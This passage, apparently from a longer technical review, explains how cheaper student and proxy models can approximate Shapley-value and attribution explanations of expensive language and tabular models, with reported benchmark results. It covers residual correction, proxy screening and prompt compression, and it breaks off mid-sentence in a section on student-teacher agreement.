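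For linear students, the two versions were about equally accurate. In one case with Shapley weights, the correction is always zero. If a linear student in the two-feature example must match the teacher on the empty and complete inputs, the best fit gives the features weights of 6 and 4 and leaves residuals of 0, −2, −2 and 0. These errors are large, but their Shapley values are zero, so the student's weights are already right. The errors also cancel on a sample of copies if the engineer fits the linear student with the appropriate weights and corrects it on the same sample. The result is identical to Leverage SHAP, a version of Kernel SHAP that chooses its masks more efficiently.

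### How much the correction helps

Witter and colleagues compared the methods on eight tabular datasets, with 40 teacher calls per feature. The table gives the mean squared error relative to the size of the true Shapley values, and its square root.

| Method | Relative squared error | Square root |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation SHAP (adds features in random orders) | 0.00148 | 3.8% |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.00088 | 3.0% |
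| RegressionMSR with a linear student | 0.00054 | 2.3% |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.00046 | 2.1% |
| RegressionMSR with a tree student | 0.00014 | 1.2% |

The tree student's squared error was 11 times lower than Permutation SHAP's, 6.5 times lower than Kernel SHAP's and 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP's. It had the lowest error on seven of the eight datasets. At 0.2 cents a call, explaining an input with 20 features would cost $1.60 with 40 calls per feature and about $2,100 with exact values.

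The tree student's advantage doesn't seem to depend on the teacher being made of trees. On the four datasets with at least 30 features, the teacher was a random forest, which should be easy for a tree student to copy, and the student's average error was 2.7 times lower than that of Leverage SHAP. On the other four, the teacher was a neural network, and the student's average error was 3.8 times lower. The advantage does depend on having enough calls, and with few of them the tree version did worse than Kernel SHAP.

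Witter and colleagues also prove that the number of calls needed for a given accuracy grows only in proportion to the number of features, if the student's fit stays the same. The guarantee is loose, though. With 20 features and ten-fold cross-fitting, it requires 200,000 calls to limit the squared error to a tenth of their measure of the student's misfit with 90% probability. The experiments used 800 calls for an input of that size.

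These comparisons test the student and the correction together. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* isolates the effect of the correction by comparing RegressionMSR with an uncorrected tree student on eight tasks, using about 100 calls per feature. RegressionMSR had the lower error on all eight, by a factor ranging from 1.4 on breast cancer data to about 12 on film reviews. This is the best evidence that correcting single-feature scores is worthwhile.

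The residual step also has the theoretical advantage of making a tree student's estimates consistent. *ShaplEIG* (2026) notes that without it, the student's scores need not converge to the teacher's even after the engineer has queried all 2ⁿ copies. Nobody would train a student after querying every copy, so consistency alone guarantees little with a realistic number of calls, but it does mean that extra calls remain useful when the student has stopped improving. *ConfoundingSHAP* (2026), which applies Shapley values to causal inference, uses RegressionMSR for its main experiments.

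### Choosing the next call

RegressionMSR fixes its sampling scheme before querying the teacher. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) chooses each new query based on earlier outputs. Its student is a Gaussian process, which gives both a prediction and a measure of uncertainty for every copy. The method queries the copies that should most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values. If the Gaussian process fits the recorded outputs exactly, it leaves no residuals on the queried copies, so it needs no separate correction.

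ShapleyOG queries each copy together with its complement, which keeps exactly the parts that the copy leaves out. Shapley values depend only on the differences within these pairs, so an error that a student makes equally on both members of a pair doesn't affect its scores. In the two-feature example, the differences are 10 − 0 = 10 and 4 − 2 = 2. Half their sum is 6 and half their difference is 4, which are the teacher's Shapley values.

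For the same total computing time, ShapleyOG was on average more accurate than RegressionMSR and other methods with fixed sampling schemes when each call took at least a tenth of a second and a few thousand calls were enough. Large language models usually take longer than that to answer. But the comparison may differ for a teacher model reached through a provider's interface, because an engineer can send thousands of fixed queries at once, while an adaptive method like ShapleyOG needs some answers before it can choose more queries.

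### From single features to interactions

The two-feature student also misses the interaction between the features entirely, which its Shapley values don't show. The teacher's interaction is 10 − 4 − 2 + 0 = 4, while the student's is 8 − 5 − 3 + 0 = 0. The residual's interaction is 2 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 4, and adding it to the student's restores the teacher's value.

ProxySHAP, the method in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, makes this kind of correction for tree students. It first calculates the student's interactions exactly. Take again a leaf with value *c*, *r* required words and *l* excluded words. For a group of *s* words, *u* of them excluded and the rest required, the leaf formula for Shapley values extends to a contribution of

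$$c\,(-1)^u\,\frac{(r-s+u)!\;(l-u)!}{(r+l-s+1)!}$$

If a leaf neither requires nor excludes some word in the group, it contributes nothing. In the "not good" tree, the leaves for "not" alone, "good" alone and both words contribute 1, −3 and −4 to the pair. The total of −6 matches the interaction calculated from the Fourier coefficients.

Computing each interaction takes one pass over the leaves, so the time is proportional to the size of the trees. In nearly all the comparisons, the leaf formula was from 2 to more than 10,000 times faster than ProxySPEX's extraction of Fourier coefficients. The exceptions were some triples in trees of depth three.

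The experimenters tested ProxySHAP on 54 datasets of tables, images, text, molecules and captioned pictures, some with more than 1,000 features. Its error was generally lower, often by orders of magnitude, than that of ProxySPEX or KernelSHAP-IQ, which extends Kernel SHAP to interactions. With a large budget, KernelSHAP-IQ sometimes had a lower error than ProxySHAP on pairwise interactions in datasets with about 30 features. For most of the larger tables, the teacher was a boosted-tree model, which favours a tree student, but ProxySHAP also did well when the teacher was a neural network.

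### When correction makes interactions worse

Correction improved estimates of Shapley values for single features. For pairs, it helped in datasets with up to 90 features if the budget was large enough. For groups of three, it made the estimates worse in datasets with more than 30 features, even with large budgets.

This is because estimates of larger interactions rely on rare copies with very large weights. Suppose an input has 20 words and the engineer draws every set size equally often. The table shows how the copy that keeps only the words in question contributes to the estimate.

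| Words in the group | Chance of drawing the copy | Its residual is multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 420 | 21 |
| 2 | 1 in 3,990 | 210 |
| 3 | 1 in 23,940 | 1,330 |

With 5,000 draws, an estimate for three words will probably not include this copy. If it does, an ordinary error by the student on that copy can outweigh the rest of the estimate.

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* proves a limit on the variance of this kind of estimate. For a group of *k* words, with *k* at least 2, it is

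$$\text{variance} \;\le\; C\,\frac{M^2\,n^{k-1}}{m}$$

where *M* is the largest absolute value of the function being sampled, here the residual, and *C* is a constant that depends only on *k*. For single words, log *n* takes the place of the power of *n*. Going from 20 words to 100 multiplies the limit by 5 for pairs and by 25 for groups of three. A better student lowers *M*, but its largest error may well be on one of the rare copies that receive the most weight.

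The resulting rule of thumb is to correct interactions only if there are fewer than 30 features, or if the number of samples is far larger than *n*ᵏ⁻¹. The required margin is large. For pairs among 60 features, *n*ᵏ⁻¹ is just 60, yet in the reported experiments, medium-sized problems met the condition only above 10,000 samples. The formula leaves out the constant and the size of the residuals, so an engineer can't use it directly to choose a safe number of samples.

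The theorem also doesn't strictly apply to ProxySHAP. It assumes that the function being sampled is fixed before the draws. ProxySHAP trains the student on the same copies that it uses for the correction, so the residual depends on the draws. Splitting the copies into one set for training and another for correction gave worse results.

This is compatible with the success of cross-fitting because a single split leaves fewer copies for both steps, while ten-fold cross-fitting trains each student on 90% of the copies and still uses every copy for correction. The ProxySHAP comparison did not include cross-fitting, which might also improve interaction estimates but would not remove the large weights on rare copies.

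### The test on CLIP

The experimenters also explained how CLIP, which matches images with captions, combines words with image patches. They used 200 captioned photographs with about 60 to 72 parts each, and between 1,000 and 100,000 calls per explanation. They estimated a form of Banzhaf interaction for pairs of parts, then inserted or deleted parts in the order given by the explanation and measured how CLIP's score changed.

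ProxySHAP without correction did better than ProxySPEX and the regression method that earlier researchers used for this task. Correction made it take about ten times as long and did not improve the result. A tree student has non-zero interactions only between parts that occur together on some path in the tree. The correction has to estimate every interaction, and 72 parts form 2,556 pairs.

In the tabular tests, correcting Banzhaf interactions between pairs stopped helping at about 35 features, even with 35,000 samples. So correction may not help here, although the second half of the rule of thumb seems to favor it with up to 100,000 calls for 72 parts. A small improvement may also have gone undetected, because the measure depends mainly on the order of the parts, and the true interactions are unknown for inputs of this size.

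For interactions in large inputs, effort is probably better spent on improving the student. Tuning the trees' settings substantially lowered ProxySHAP's error. On datasets with more than 1,000 features, 2,000 trees of depth three did better than the default of 100 trees of depth six at every budget.

### When the target is itself a stand-in

Correction makes the student's explanation match the function that supplied the residuals, which may not be the function the user wants to know about. *SurrogateSHAP* (Lu, Gadgil and colleagues, 2026) has this problem. It divides credit for an image generator among the artists, brands or hospitals whose pictures the generator was trained on. The parts that can be removed are the contributors, and the output is a property of the generated images, such as their aesthetic score.

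The real value function requires training a new generator for every set of contributors. Training took almost four hours per set for a small generator covering 20 classes of photograph. Lu and colleagues instead keep the generator trained on everyone's data and use it to generate only images that match the prompts of the contributors in the set. This takes 11 minutes. They fit boosted trees to the results and compute Shapley values with TreeSHAP.

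If *v* is the value function with real retraining, *f* is the stand-in and *g* is the tree student, the error has two parts:

$$\lVert \phi(g) - \phi(v) \rVert \;\le\; \lVert \phi(g - f) \rVert + \lVert \phi(f - v) \rVert$$

The first part is the student's misfit, which more queries or a residual correction can reduce. The second is the gap between the stand-in and real retraining, which more queries to the stand-in cannot reduce. Suppose the two-feature teacher is a stand-in for a function with outputs 0, 2, 4 and 10 and Shapley values 4 and 6. A perfectly corrected student would give 6 and 4, and so rank the two contributors in the wrong order.

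Lu and colleagues prove that the stand-in's outputs are close to the real ones if leaving out some contributors barely changes what the generator produces for the remaining prompts. They measured the gap on 100 sets for each task. As a baseline, they retrained the generators with different random seeds, since even real retraining gives different results each time. The table gives average errors relative to the range of the outputs.

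| Task | Error of the stand-in | Difference between retrainings | Minutes per set: stand-in, retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs in 20 classes | 0.037 | 0.023 | 11, 234 |
| Paintings by 258 artists | 0.068 | 0.057 | 11, 129 |
| Products of 100 fashion brands | 0.192 | 0.087 | 35, 105 |

The stand-in is nearly as good as another round of training for the paintings. For the fashion brands, its error is more than twice the random variation and it is only three times as fast, so there is much less reason to use it.

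Lu and colleagues tested both errors together by using the scores to predict the results of real retraining on new sets of contributors. The rank correlations ranged from 0.32 for the diversity of the fashion images to 0.80 for one measure of photograph quality. These were higher than the correlations for any other method they tried, but 0.32 is too low to justify paying brands according to their scores.

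One case study checked the scores more directly. A generator trained on skin images from ten hospitals produced images in which signs of the patient's sex and signs of melanoma had a correlation of 0.21. The scores identified one hospital as the main source of this correlation. When Lu and colleagues retrained the generator without that hospital's images, the correlation fell almost to zero. Removing instead the hospital whose own data had the strongest correlation between sex and melanoma lowered it only to 0.11.

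SurrogateSHAP does not correct its student's residuals, but the same method could in principle reduce both errors. By linearity, φ(*v*) = φ(*g*) + φ(*v* − *g*), so the engineer could retrain on a modest number of sets and estimate the second term from the residuals on those sets. The student would still learn from thousands of queries that need no retraining, and the retrainings would be used only for the correction. The engineer would need to run enough of them, because with only a few, the noise in the correction could easily be larger than the error it is meant to remove.

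## Small language models that stand in for large ones

A tree student fitted to masked copies of one prompt receives only a list of the remaining words, without their meanings, so the engineer needs thousands of new teacher calls for the next prompt. A small language model takes the text itself as input. An engineer can train one on the teacher's outputs and use it on many inputs, or skip that training and rely on language models' tendency to respond similarly to the same text.

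### The Causal Proxy Model

Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, trained students to predict how a teacher's output would change if one thing the text describes were different, which word scores don't show. The teachers were four small text classifiers that predict a restaurant review's rating, from one to five stars. A user might ask how the predicted rating would change if the food had been bad but the ambiance, noise and service had stayed the same. The students, called Causal Proxy Models, learn from the teachers' outputs.

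An exact answer requires a second review that differs from the first only in its description of the food. Crowdworkers created many such pairs for the CEBaB dataset by editing 2,299 real reviews, changing one of the four concepts at a time, which brought the total to 15,089 texts. If *x* is a review and *x̃* is its edited version, the effect of the change on the teacher's output is *f*(*x̃*) − *f*(*x*). A new review has no edited version, so the student has to predict the teacher's output on the missing version from the original review and a label for the change.

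In the simpler of two versions, the label is a special token *c* added to the review, such as one for "food becomes negative". The training loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = H\bigl(f(x),\,g(x)\bigr) + 3\,H\bigl(f(\tilde x),\,g(x, c)\bigr)$$

where *H* is the cross-entropy between the two models' softened probabilities. The first term is ordinary distillation. The second trains the student to match the teacher's output on the edited review when the student's own input is the original review plus the token. The explanation is then *g*(*x*, *c*) − *f*(*x*).

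In the other version, Wu and colleagues reserve a block of the student's internal activations for each concept instead of using such a token. To simulate bad food, they run the student on another review that complains about food, copy the food block from that run into the run on the original review, and train the student so that the resulting output matches *f*(*x̃*). The copied block is the student's only source of information about the change, so training makes the student encode the information it needs about food in that block.

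The benchmark measures the average distance between the predicted effect and the true one, each a list of five numbers. With BERT as the teacher, the best earlier method had an error of 0.74, and both versions of the student reached 0.45. The version with concept blocks reduced the error from 0.60 to 0.41 for GPT-2 and from 0.73 to 0.54 for an LSTM, an older type of network. These are large improvements, but if the five numbers are probabilities, an error of 0.45 is still about a third of 1.41, the distance between certainty about one rating and certainty about another.

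Human edits are expensive, so Wu and colleagues also tried pairing each review with another real review that differed in the label of only one concept. These pairs came from only 1,755 reviews. With them, the first version's error for BERT was 0.63, which preserves a little over a third of the improvement gained with human edits.

Another method uses no student. Wu and colleagues had GPT-3 edit each review and then queried the teacher on the edited version. With human edits as examples in the prompt, the errors were 0.43 for GPT-2 and 0.49 for the LSTM, slightly worse than the concept-block student for one teacher and better for the other. Current language models write far better edits than GPT-3 did, so someone who wants to know the effect of bad food on one rating should probably have a model rewrite the review, then query the teacher once.

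A Causal Proxy Model also takes at least as much compute to run as its teacher, because it has the same architecture. It starts from the teacher's own weights, so nobody can train one for a closed model. Stanton and colleagues finally got an almost perfect copy by starting near the teacher's weights, so the benchmark results are weak evidence of how well a smaller student would do.

Wu and colleagues also computed word scores for each concept block, using only the gradients that pass through that block. For a review that complained of loud music and praised the waiters and the pasta, the noise block's scores highlighted "loud", and the service block's scores highlighted "friendly" and "waiter" but also, wrongly, "delicious". The blocks' total scores ranged from −0.98 for noise to +1.16 for service. At the same places in the original teacher, the totals all lay between +0.03 and +0.26, and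 the highlighted words did not match the concepts. The student's training produced the separation between concepts, so these scores explain the student and not the teacher.

Wu and colleagues suggest replacing the teacher with the student. The concept-block students trained on human edits had F1 scores within 0.03 of their teachers' on the original task. They also predicted how edits to reviews would change their own outputs more accurately than they predicted the changes in their teachers' outputs, with errors of 0.36 instead of 0.41 for GPT-2 and 0.42 instead of 0.54 for the LSTM. Replacing the teacher avoids most of the difficulty of explaining one model through another, but it is an option only for someone who can change the model in use.

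### A student trained on prompts and responses alone

Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, assume that the teacher returns only text. They try to identify which sentences of a prompt led to a given sentence of the response. Their student has 181 million parameters, about 110 million of which belong to a ready-made sentence encoder that stays unchanged during training.

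This student can't write a response. It takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, the energy *E*, which should be low if the two belong together. Training compares each real pair with mismatched ones:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{-E(x,y)/\tau}}{e^{-E(x,y)/\tau} + \sum_{(x',y')} e^{-E(x',y')/\tau}}$$

The sum is over the mismatched pairs, and τ is 0.1. If there is only one mismatched pair and the real pair's energy is 0.2 lower, the fraction is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. A larger difference lowers the loss further.

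Rezaee and colleagues use two kinds of mismatched prompt-response pairs. The first kind keeps the prompt but replaces the teacher's response with one from a person or another language model, so that the student learns what the teacher's own responses look like. The second kind deletes random sentences from both the prompt and the response, then replaces one of the two with what remains of a different prompt or response. This should teach the student which parts of a response go with which parts of a prompt. The second kind gets 90% of the weight.

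A second network then learns to choose sentences. For a target sentence *y*, it gives each prompt sentence a number between 0 and 1, and these numbers *m* split the prompt into a selected part and a remainder. Its loss is

$$E(x_{\text{selected}},\,y) - E(x_{\text{rest}},\,y) + \lambda \sum_i m_i$$

so it tries to select few sentences that fit the target well and to leave behind sentences that fit it badly. Like FastSHAP, it is an amortised explainer, so it needs no teacher calls once trained.

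The student needed training on both kinds of mismatch to perform best. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 500 sets of a response sentence, a prompt sentence that could have led to it, and a distractor on the same topic. A student trained only to recognise the teacher's style preferred the right prompt sentence 57.2% of the time, where chance is 50%. Training only on the partial pairs raised this to 84.2%, and training on both raised it to 95.4%.

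That test measures whether the student can tell relevant sentences from irrelevant ones, and relevance is much the same for every teacher. A mismatched pair from the second kind of training would look wrong whichever language model had written the response. So the student may have learned mostly which prompt sentences *ought* to matter. Stanton and colleagues' control would help check this by training a second student on another language model's responses and testing whether it explains the first teacher just as well.

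Rezaee and colleagues also asked five language models to score the prompt sentences, and compared the results with their explainer's choices. For GPT-4o mini's answers to questions from Reddit and similar sources, the explainer's top sentence was among the scoring model's top choices 64% to 75% of the time. This measure is lenient because it accepts any sentence with either of the two highest scores. In prompts with only two sentences, any choice counted as correct.

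The better tests changed the teacher's input. The teacher had to write a person's biography from a list of facts. Rezaee and colleagues queried it once with only the selected facts and once with only the others, and measured how well the target sentence was preserved each time. The score is the first result minus the second. The table shows the scores for Llama-3.1-8B under three measures of preservation.

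| How the facts were selected | Logical entailment | Sentence similarity | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-based explainer | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| Matching words between fact and sentence | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| LIME, using generated text | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| Asking Llama itself | 0.066 | −0.099 | −0.147 |
| At random | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

LIME did better on all three measures, and simple word matching did far better on two. Rezaee and colleagues attribute this to overlapping wording and prefer the entailment measure. Even on that measure, their explainer didn't always beat the teacher model's own selections, scoring 0.228 against 0.289 when the teacher was Gemma-2-9B.

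The random selections score below zero mostly because they contain too few facts to support a biography, while the facts left out are usually enough to support one. Selecting more facts gives a method an advantage on both halves of the score, so differences between methods are hard to interpret unless they all select the same number.

The reason to use this student is therefore that it saves computation. Training took about 20,000 teacher calls and 30 hours on two modest graphics cards. LIME needed 1,000 calls for each prompt, so the student uses fewer calls overall after 20 prompts. But each student covers only one teacher and one kind of task, and its explanations seem somewhat worse than LIME's.

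### Scoring the teacher's response with a smaller model

An untrained proxy needs no training calls at all. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, use one to find out which parts of a long context led a language model to its answer. They start from leave-one-out scores. If the teacher gives response *R* to question *Q* with context *C*, the score of sentence *s* is

$$\log p(R \mid Q, C) - \log p(R \mid Q, C \setminus s)$$

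This is how much the response's log-probability falls when the sentence is missing.

The proxy computes the same difference with its own probabilities, but *R* is still the teacher's response. The proxy's probabilities therefore only have to change as the teacher's would when the sentence is removed, and the proxy doesn't have to produce the answer itself. The proxies came from the same model family as the teacher, with a similar architecture and training data.

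On HotpotQA, the scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model correlated at 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter teacher. A 1-billion-parameter model reached 0.88. Most sentences in a context have almost no effect, so a few large scores can dominate these correlations. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel therefore tested whether the proxy finds the sentences with unusually high scores. The ten sentences that the 8-billion-parameter model ranked highest included 85% of those high-scoring sentences.

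An engineer can recover some of the lost accuracy by using the proxy to shortlist sentences and the teacher to rescore them. If the engineer keeps the ten sentences that the 8-billion model ranks highest in a context of 40, the formula in *AttriBoT* gives about a sixth of the compute needed to score every sentence with the teacher. Using the proxy alone would take about a ninth. The new scores describe the teacher's behaviour in a context of ten sentences, which may differ from its behaviour with all 40.

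The paper's headline speed-up of over 300 times combines the proxy with two other techniques. One stores calculations for the text before the missing sentence, which made computing exact scores about 1.6 times faster. The other removes whole paragraphs first, then scores single sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered. A paragraph's score correlated at 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores.

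The models can still differ when the response is fixed. The teacher may have learned a fact in training that the small model did not. Removing the sentence that states this fact would then barely change the response's probability under the teacher but sharply lower it under the small model, so the small model would overrate the sentence's importance to the teacher. This may be why Liu, Kandpal and Raffel found that their faster methods matched human annotations of the important sentences more closely than they matched the teacher's own scores. People mark the sentences that contain the answer, whether or not the model needs them.

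*RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) applies the idea to closed models. GPT-4o mini writes a response in a single call, and an open Qwen model with 8 billion parameters then computes how the probability of that response changes when words are removed from the prompt. A weighted linear regression, as in LIME, turns these changes into scores. The scores are absolute values, so they don't show whether a word made the response more or less likely.

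Picov and Goru hand-labelled the five most influential words in each of 50 exam questions and compared them with the words that scored highest. RoPE-LIME had an F1 score of 0.51, and an earlier method that has GPT-4o mini write a new response to each masked prompt had 0.37. But the labels reflect which words seemed important to people. Picov and Goru did not compare the proxy's scores with GPT-4o mini's own scores, so the proxy may have found the key words in each question without showing how GPT-4o mini used them.

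### Testing a proxy before relying on it

Liu and colleagues compare a proxy with its teacher. Their method first tests whether the proxy's explanations are good enough for a task. It then checks each input separately and uses the teacher instead when that check fails.

They measure an explanation by how well it predicts the teacher. Write *e* for the linear model that LIME or Kernel SHAP fits to the masked copies. Its fidelity for input *x* is

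$$q(x) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\,\mathbf{1}\bigl[e(z) = f(z)\bigr]$$

which is the share of masked copies *z* on which the linear model gives the teacher's answer. The linear model can come from the teacher's own outputs or from the proxy's, but the comparison is always with the teacher.

The test for a task goes as follows:

1. Draw an input on which the proxy and the teacher give the same answer.
2. Compute an explanation from each model and measure the fidelity of both.
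3. Record the difference *d* = *q*(proxy) − 0.9 *q*(teacher).
4. Calculate a 95% confidence interval for the average of all the differences so far.
5. Accept the proxy if the whole interval is above zero, and reject it if the whole interval is below zero. Otherwise draw another input, up to a maximum of 50.

The interval is the usual one for a paired *t*-test,

$$\bar d \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

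where *s* is the standard deviation of the *n* differences and *t* is about 2 for moderate *n*. Pairing helps because some inputs are hard to explain with any linear model, which lowers both fidelities together. If no decision comes after 50 inputs, the proxy fails. Ordinary *t* intervals assume a single look at the data, and checking after every input gives chance more opportunities to produce a wrong decision, so the real error rate could be above 5%.

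Once a proxy has passed, the method calls the teacher once for each new input and compares the two models' answers. If they match, the user gets the proxy's explanation. If they differ, the method computes the explanation on the teacher, with no savings. Wood-Doughty and colleagues suggested the same check for their linear students, and it has the same weakness here because it compares the models only on the complete input.

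LIME explanations from Qwen 2.5 7B predicted GPT-4o's answers to high school chemistry questions much better when the two models gave the same answer. They predicted the answer on 73.4% of masked copies of those questions, compared with 58.6% over all questions. GPT-4o's own explanations predicted it on 80.4% over all questions.

### What 90% fidelity means

The experiments covered 12 models, all since superseded. Five were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card and served as proxies. The other seven, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.1 70B, served as teachers. Each explanation used 1,000 masked copies.

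The 90% requirement is relative to the teacher's own explanations, which are not always good. The table shows the fidelity of LIME explanations with GPT-4o as the teacher and Qwen 2.5 7B as the proxy.

| Task | From GPT-4o | From the proxy | Proxy as share of GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of single sentences (SST) | 91.7% | 89.6% | 98% |
| Multiple-choice exams (MMLU) | 88.0% | 80.8% | 92% |
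| Short answers to search queries (Natural Questions) | 97.7% | 89.4% | 92% |
| Sentiment of long film reviews | 78.4% | 70.9% | 90% |
| Detecting fake news | 84.0% | 78.3% | 93% |
| Short answers (Web Questions) | 90.1% | 84.3% | 94% |

For long film reviews, the proxy just meets the requirement with an explanation that gives the wrong answer on 29% of masked copies.

A high fidelity can also overstate how good an explanation is. Suppose GPT-4o keeps its original answer on 85% of the masked copies of a sentence. A linear model with no useful weights, which always predicts that answer, then has a fidelity of 85%. If GPT-4o's own explanation has a fidelity of 92%, the useless model's 85% is about 92% of that, so it passes the test. Subtracting the fidelity of a constant answer from both figures would make the test much stricter. Fidelity also compares predicted answers, while the user reads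 the scores, and two linear models can predict the same answers with quite different scores.

Liu and colleagues checked their screening against the results on all the data. With LIME, the proxies that passed met the requirement 100% of the time for sentiment, 99.4% for MMLU and 94.1% for Natural Questions. With Kernel SHAP, they always met it. Proxies that passed wrongly still averaged more than 89% of the teacher's fidelity. These rates would be more informative next to the share of all pairs that met the requirement, because if nearly all did, a screening that passed every pair would also look precise.

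Screening with LIME missed 20% to 24% of the adequate proxies, and screening with Kernel SHAP missed about 3% to 4%. These misses matter less, because an engineer can screen several small models at once and needs only one to pass. Generating the teacher's outputs is the expensive part, but the method stores them and reuses them for every candidate.

### Where the money goes

The cost relative to explaining every input on the teacher is

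$$\frac{C_{\text{proxy}} + C_{\text{fallback}} + C_{\text{screening}}}{C_{\text{teacher}}}$$

Liu and colleagues report that proxies reduce the cost of explaining GPT-4o to 9.5% of the direct cost, averaged over three tasks and two explanation methods. This figure is for a proxy that runs locally and is counted as free. The table gives the cost of LIME explanations as a percentage of the direct cost. The first figure in each cell is for the best proxy at its provider's price, and the second is for the best local proxy.

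| Teacher | Sentiment | MMLU | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.7, 7.1 | 20.7, 17.8 | 8.1, 3.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 32.5, 7.6 | 34.7, 20.1 | 10.5, 8.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 21.7, 7.5 | 32.8, 18.8 | 10.8, 6.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 14.2, 6.2 | 29.4, 16.5 | 10.6, 5.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.8, 9.7 | 25.3, 17.3 | 15.1, 7.1 |

Savings on MMLU are much smaller than on sentiment, even when the proxy is free and the only costs are screening and fallback. A small model gets more exam questions wrong than GPT-4o does, so the two disagree more often and the method more often falls back to GPT-4o at full price. Screening also has to be repeated for each of the five subjects, and its cost is spread over only 1,321 test questions in total.

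The figures for Natural Questions are harder to believe. A cost of 3.9% pays for direct explanations of about eight of the 200 questions. GPT-4o and a small Qwen model must have worded their answers differently on far more than eight, so the same-answer check was probably very loose for written answers, or it seldom triggered the fallback. An earlier version of the paper gave Liu and colleagues' overall cost as 11%, and the whole change for GPT-4o comes from this task.

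The saving also depends on having many inputs to explain, because the teacher must fully explain every input used for screening. Suppose screening takes 30 inputs and the models disagree on 5% of the rest, which the teacher must also explain. With 1,000 inputs, the teacher explains about 79, or 8%. With the 50 inputs in the prompt-shortening example that motivates the method, it explains about 31, or 62%. If screening takes all 50, the method saves nothing.

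### Shortening prompts and removing bad examples

Liu and colleagues then used the explanations to improve prompts for GPT-4o, which tests the explanations more directly than measuring fidelity does. In the first experiment, they used Kernel SHAP to score each worked example in the prompt, then removed the lowest-scoring examples as long as GPT-4o kept at least 90% of its original performance. The table shows the share of examples they could remove.

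| Task | At random | LLMLingua | Proxy's scores | GPT-4o's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU chemistry | 29.0% | 38.7% | 41.0% | 49.2% |
| MMLU computer science | 35.6% | 38.3% | 43.0% | 50.2% |
| MMLU microeconomics | 59.8% | 62.5% | 67.6% | 72.8% |
| MMLU psychology | 61.0% | 66.1% | 69.8% | 72.8% |
| MMLU world history | 43.4% | 46.3% | 52.0% | 57.0% |
| Completing descriptions (HellaSwag) | 58.8% | 62.7% | 70.1% | 75.5% |
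| Arithmetic word problems (GSM8K) | 25.3% | 28.9% | 35.5% | 37.2% |
| Everyday physics (PIQA) | 54.3% | 58.7% | 64.5% | 69.2% |

The proxy's scores beat LLMLingua, an existing prompt-compression method, on every task. Averaged over the tasks, random deletion removed 45.9% of the examples, the proxy's scores removed 55.4% and GPT-4o's own scores removed 60.5%. Liu and colleagues report that the proxy's scores achieved 91.3% of what GPT-4o's did, but random deletion achieved about three quarters. Measured as improvement over random deletion, the proxy's scores provided about 65% of the benefit of GPT-4o's, which is lower but still useful.

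In the second experiment, the experimenters added harmful examples to a prompt until GPT-4o's accuracy fell below 80%, then removed every example with a negative score. On sentiment, accuracy rose to 94.0% with the proxy's scores and 94.2% with GPT-4o's, compared with 87.1% after random deletion. On PIQA, accuracy was 90.7% with the proxy's scores, 91.5% with GPT-4o's and 79.6% after random deletion. On both tasks, using the proxy's scores gave over 90% of the improvement over random deletion that using GPT-4o's scores gave.

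The proxy probably did better in the second experiment because an example that misleads GPT-4o is likely to mislead a small model too. Detecting such an example requires only the sign of its score and little information specific to GPT-4o. A small model is less reliable for identifying which of several good examples GPT-4o doesn't need, because that depends more on what GPT-4o has already learned.

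### Hard reasoning and closer imitation

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a small proxy may stop matching a large model on tasks that need very strong reasoning, such as complex symbolic logic. There is already some sign of this in their results: even GPT-4o's explanations fit worse in chemistry and computer science than in the three social science subjects, perhaps because one missing number can change the answer to a calculation. If the proxy stopped matching, the method would use the large model more often, which would keep the explanations reliable but lose the savings. The same-answer check would also miss some failures, because a proxy can reach the right answer to a logic problem by a shortcut while the large model works it out, and the check would still accept the proxy's explanation.

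They suggest lightly fine-tuning the proxy to match the teacher, which would turn it into a student, but leave this to future work. The outputs stored during screening would work well as training data because they are the teacher's answers on the same kind of masked copies that the explanation uses. Screening 30 inputs with 1,000 copies each would provide 30,000 training examples without querying the teacher again. The engineer would then have to screen the new student on other inputs.

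The residual correction is another way to use a few more teacher calls, and it works even with a language model that was never trained to imitate the teacher. The engineer estimates the proxy's Shapley values from thousands of proxy calls and the residual's Shapley values from a smaller number of calls to both models. Cross-fitting is unnecessary if the proxy wasn't trained on the teacher's outputs. If the typical residual is a third as large as the teacher's typical output, the correction needs roughly a ninth as many teacher calls as estimating the scores from the teacher alone. The method requires a numerical output from the teacher, such as the log-probability of an answer.

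## Whether models that agree on answers agree on reasons

If two input columns always hold the same values, a student model can copy one while its teacher copies the other, and the two models will give the same answers for different reasons. This example is artificial, so it takes experiments to show whether ordinary training produces anything like it.

### Birds and backgrounds

Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues tested this with photographs of birds in *Good Teachers Explain* (2024). In the training photographs, waterbirds appear over water and landbirds over land, so a model can classify them by the bird or by the background. The teacher was a network already trained to focus on the bird. A smaller student learned from the teacher's outputs on these photographs, and the researchers then compared the two models on photographs with the backgrounds swapped.

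The student agreed with its teacher on 95.5% of ordinary test photographs but only 61.8% of the swapped ones, where random guessing would produce 50% agreement. It had evidently learned to rely on the background much more than its teacher did, though this difference barely showed on ordinary photographs. The background often misled the teacher too. The student classified only 31.1% of the swapped photographs correctly, so the two models must have agreed on the wrong answer for at least 30.7% of them.

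The researchers' remedy is to train the student on the teacher's explanations as well as its outputs:

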